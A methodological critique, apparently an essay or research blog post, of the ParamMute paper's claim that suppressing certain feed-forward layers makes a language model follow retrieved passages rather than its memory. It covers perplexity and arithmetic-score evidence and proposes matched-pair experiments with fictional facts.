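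A damaged model can also score well on memory recall, where lower is better, because a model that writes nonsense never repeats its old answer. Suppressing whole blocks gave the lowest memory recall, at 6.03, but also nearly the lowest context recall. Huang and colleagues allow for this by also reporting memory recall as a share of the two scores combined. On that measure ParamMute still does better than training alone, at 8.34% against 9.34%. But each row gives a single score with no measure of spread, so the one-point difference could depend partly on the training run.

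### Suppression also made the passage harder to use

The second row of the table looks like the cleanest test, because the model has no extra training. Suppression alone raises context recall by five points and lowers memory recall by nearly as much. If that were the only result, it would strongly support the claim.

Huang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicts the correct answer on the same unfaithful group. The table gives the perplexity of that answer (lower is better).

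| Model | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 28.44 | 7.35 |
| Suppressed, no fine-tuning | 261.89 | 46.89 |
| ParamMute | Infinite | 1.62 |

Without the passage, suppression raises the perplexity of the right answer from 28 to 262. The paper interprets this as confirmation that suppression reduces dependence on memory. But the model's memory is wrong on these questions, so the rise doesn't show that the model lost the mistaken belief that suppression was supposed to remove.

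The results with the passage are stronger evidence against the claim. The passage puts the answer in the prompt, so a model that has lost only its stored facts should still be able to read it. Yet suppression raised perplexity to more than six times its original value. In log terms, this increase is about 83% of the increase without the passage, so by this measure suppression harmed reading almost as much as answering without the passage.

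The suppressed model has better context recall but much worse perplexity, and the reason isn't clear. Perplexity depends on the exact wording, so a model could start its answers differently and still include the right name. The full ParamMute model's infinite perplexity without a passage is weak evidence about the suppressed layers, because the training penalty directly encourages the model to do badly when it has no passage.

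A comparison of the wording of the answers has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues scored how similar each model's answer was to the old answer from memory and to the answer from the passage. The unmodified model with a passage scored 0.63 for memory and 0.81 for the passage. The suppressed model scored 0.49 and 0.63, the lowest similarity to memory of any model they compared. The paper doesn't specify whether the suppressed model also had the passage. If it did, both similarities fell by 22%, which looks more like general damage than a shift from memory to the passage. If it didn't, it should be compared with the unmodified model without a passage, which scored 1.00 and 0.58. In that case, similarity to memory fell by about half and similarity to the passage rose slightly, which is more favourable to the claim.

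### Was the passage in the prompt?

The meaning of the original activation gap depends on what was in the prompt when Huang and colleagues recorded the model's activity, and the paper doesn't state this either. The prompt probably included the passage. According to the project page, the script that finds the layers requires the model's answer from memory, a note of whether that answer is right, and a prompt that contains the passage. The poster also labels the activations with both the passage and the question.

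It is still unclear which answer the model was processing. The researchers may have placed the old answer after the prompt and recorded activity on its tokens. The model would then be processing words that contradict the passage in the prompt for the unfaithful group, and words that agree with it for the faithful group. The gap in activity might therefore reflect how improbable the words were given the passage. Loss was above 5.0 for unfaithful answers and around 4 for faithful ones, which means that, on average, the model gave a token of an unfaithful answer well under half the probability of a token of a faithful one.

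The other possibility is that the model wrote a new answer when given the passage, and the researchers kept the old answer's label. If so, most of the answers labeled "unfaithful" would follow the passage, and their labels would be wrong, because on these questions the unmodified model scored 63.37 for matching the passage and only 10.89 for matching its memory.

If the prompt had no passage after all, every answer came from memory. The gap would then separate correct recall from incorrect recall.

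In all three arrangements, the groups clearly differ in whether the model knew the answer, but none of the arrangements compares answers from memory with answers from the passage. Questions the model gets wrong are likely to involve more obscure people and events, and it is probably less confident in its answers to them. Requiring three of five answers to agree removes the least certain cases, but an answer that appears three times passes just as one that appears five times does.

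Confidence doesn't always change in the expected direction, so it is hard to correct for by argument alone. *Task Matters* (2025) cites earlier work in which stronger models had more confidence in their own incorrect knowledge than in the passage. The direction of the activity gap isn't reliable either. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, associate more active neurons with better answers, while in ParamMute the more active group contains the wrong answers. The score in *ReDeEP*, which measures how far a layer shifts the prediction, was also lower when the model knew the true answer.

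### The loss of arithmetic

If the eight layers mainly held facts, suppressing them should hurt tests of knowledge and leave other abilities mostly intact. Huang and colleagues ran the models on two tests that bear on this:

| Test | Fine-tuned, no suppression | Full suppression |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 64.06% | 9.93% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.24% | 27.90% |

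A GSM8K problem supplies its own facts, such as how many eggs a farmer collects and what each one sells for. To solve it, a model has to follow the story, choose the right operations and carry results from one step to the next. When the eight layers were off, the model's score fell by about 85%, from 845 correct answers to 131 on the test's 1,319 problems.

GPQA depends much more on specialist knowledge, but each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The model initially scored only four points above that. Its score fell to 27.90%, a drop of six questions out of 448, and a model with no knowledge left would probably not have scored much lower. GPQA therefore can't show whether the suppressed layers held knowledge. A test the model does well on without help would be more informative, and the faithful group of CoFaithfulQA contains about 24,000 suitable questions.

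Huang and colleagues report on their poster that context recall drops sharply when they suppress more than ten layers, and say that this "may disrupt essential functions beyond knowledge storage". They normally suppress eight. The arithmetic scores suggest that suppression disrupts such functions well before it lowers context recall, which mostly requires the model to find a short answer in a passage.

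In the claim that unfaithful answers come from memory, "memory" has to mean facts that the model can supply without finding them in the prompt. A defender of the claim could argue that arithmetic is memory too, since the weights contain whatever the model knows about multiplication, and a model that can't recall that 7 × 8 is 56 will fail many problems. But the weights also contain grammar and the ability to find a name in a passage. If all of this counts as memory, every layer holds memory, and suppressing any layer would reduce it.

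A more modest explanation fits the results about as well: feed-forward layers at this depth play a large part in producing specific answers of many kinds, including facts, sums and inferences. Copying a name from a passage depends more on attention, so suppressing these layers impairs it less. Suppression would then favour the passage's answer even if the layers don't specifically store facts. It could still be useful for a system that only has to quote documents.

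### A quick test with the existing data

A first check needs no new questions. In the faithful group, the model's memory and the passage give the same answer, so one can keep both the question and the answer tokens fixed and change only the passage:

- With the real passage, the model can read the answer or recall it.
- With a passage of the same length from another question, it has to recall the answer.

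If the activation ratio reflects the use of memory, it should be higher with the unrelated passage, and in the same eight layers. Yeh and colleagues similarly compared answers with and without a document, but using an unrelated passage instead of none keeps the length and position of the text the same.

If the ratio doesn't rise, that counts against the claim. A rise would support the claim but not settle it, because the model will also be less confident in its answer without the real passage. The model may also keep answering from memory when the real passage is present, which would make the difference too small to detect.

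### The experiment that would decide

To separate the two sources properly, the same answer has to come from memory in one condition and only from the passage in the other. No single model can do this for a fact it already knows, since it can't be made to forget the fact for one prompt. Two copies of a model that have learned different facts can:

1. Invent several hundred facts about fictional people, for instance that Mara Ellison was born in Oslo, and split them at random into two halves.
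2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the first half and another copy on the second, with several wordings of each fact.
3. Ask both copies every question. The copy that learned the fact gets a passage that doesn't give the answer, and the other copy gets a passage of the same length that does.
4. Place the same answer text after both prompts, and record the activation ratio from the last token of the prompt to the last token of the answer.
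5. Keep the pairs in which both copies give the answer nearly the same probability, and compare the ratios within each pair.

Each copy answers half of the questions from memory and half from a passage, so a general difference in activity between the copies cancels out. The question and the answer tokens are identical within a pair, which removes differences in topic, wording and length.

The passage without the answer should still mention Mara Ellison and Oslo, but in unrelated sentences. Otherwise only one of the two prompts would contain the answer word, which could affect neurons that respond to repetition. Replacing "Oslo" with "Lima" in both passages tests where each answer came from. Only the answer that relies on the passage should change, and pairs that fail this test should be dropped.

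Step 5 is needed because a difference in confidence alone could produce a gap. Suppose a layer's ratio is 24% whenever the model is unsure and 23% whenever it is confident, whatever the source of the answer. If the model is unsure of 70% of its answers from memory and 30% of its answers from a passage, the averages are 23.7% and 23.3%. That gap of 0.4 points would look like the one Huang and colleagues plotted, even though the source has no effect. Comparing answers that have the same probability removes the gap. The entropy of the predictions should also match, because two predictions can give "Oslo" the same probability but spread the rest differently.

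The experiment could be small. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of one percentage point, about 90 pairs are enough to detect a true gap of 0.3 percentage points 80% of the time. Fixing the eight layers in advance would avoid choosing them with the same data used for the test.

Facts from a short fine-tuning run may be stored differently from facts that appeared many times in the model's original training. A second version should therefore use real facts, with conflicting evidence. *LLM Knowledge Conflict*, a public dataset, has much of the material. For each question, it includes the model's answer from memory, an answer that contradicts it, and supporting evidence for both. One could record activity on each answer after each kind of evidence. This version is less controlled because the answers are different words, but it covers ordinary knowledge.

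The last step is to suppress the eight layers on the same matched pairs. Suppose the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.8 on both copies of a prompt before suppression. If suppression lowers this to 0.3 on the copy where the model has to recall the fact, but only to 0.75 on the copy where it can read the fact, the layers matter specifically for recall. If the probability drops to about 0.4 on both, the layers are needed for answering in general. The control would be to suppress other layers, chosen so that suppressing them does equal damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

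The layers might be essential for recall even if their activation ratio is the same whether the model answers from memory or from its documents. Suppressing them would then be a sensible way to make the model follow its documents, but we could not tell where an answer came from by counting their active neurons.
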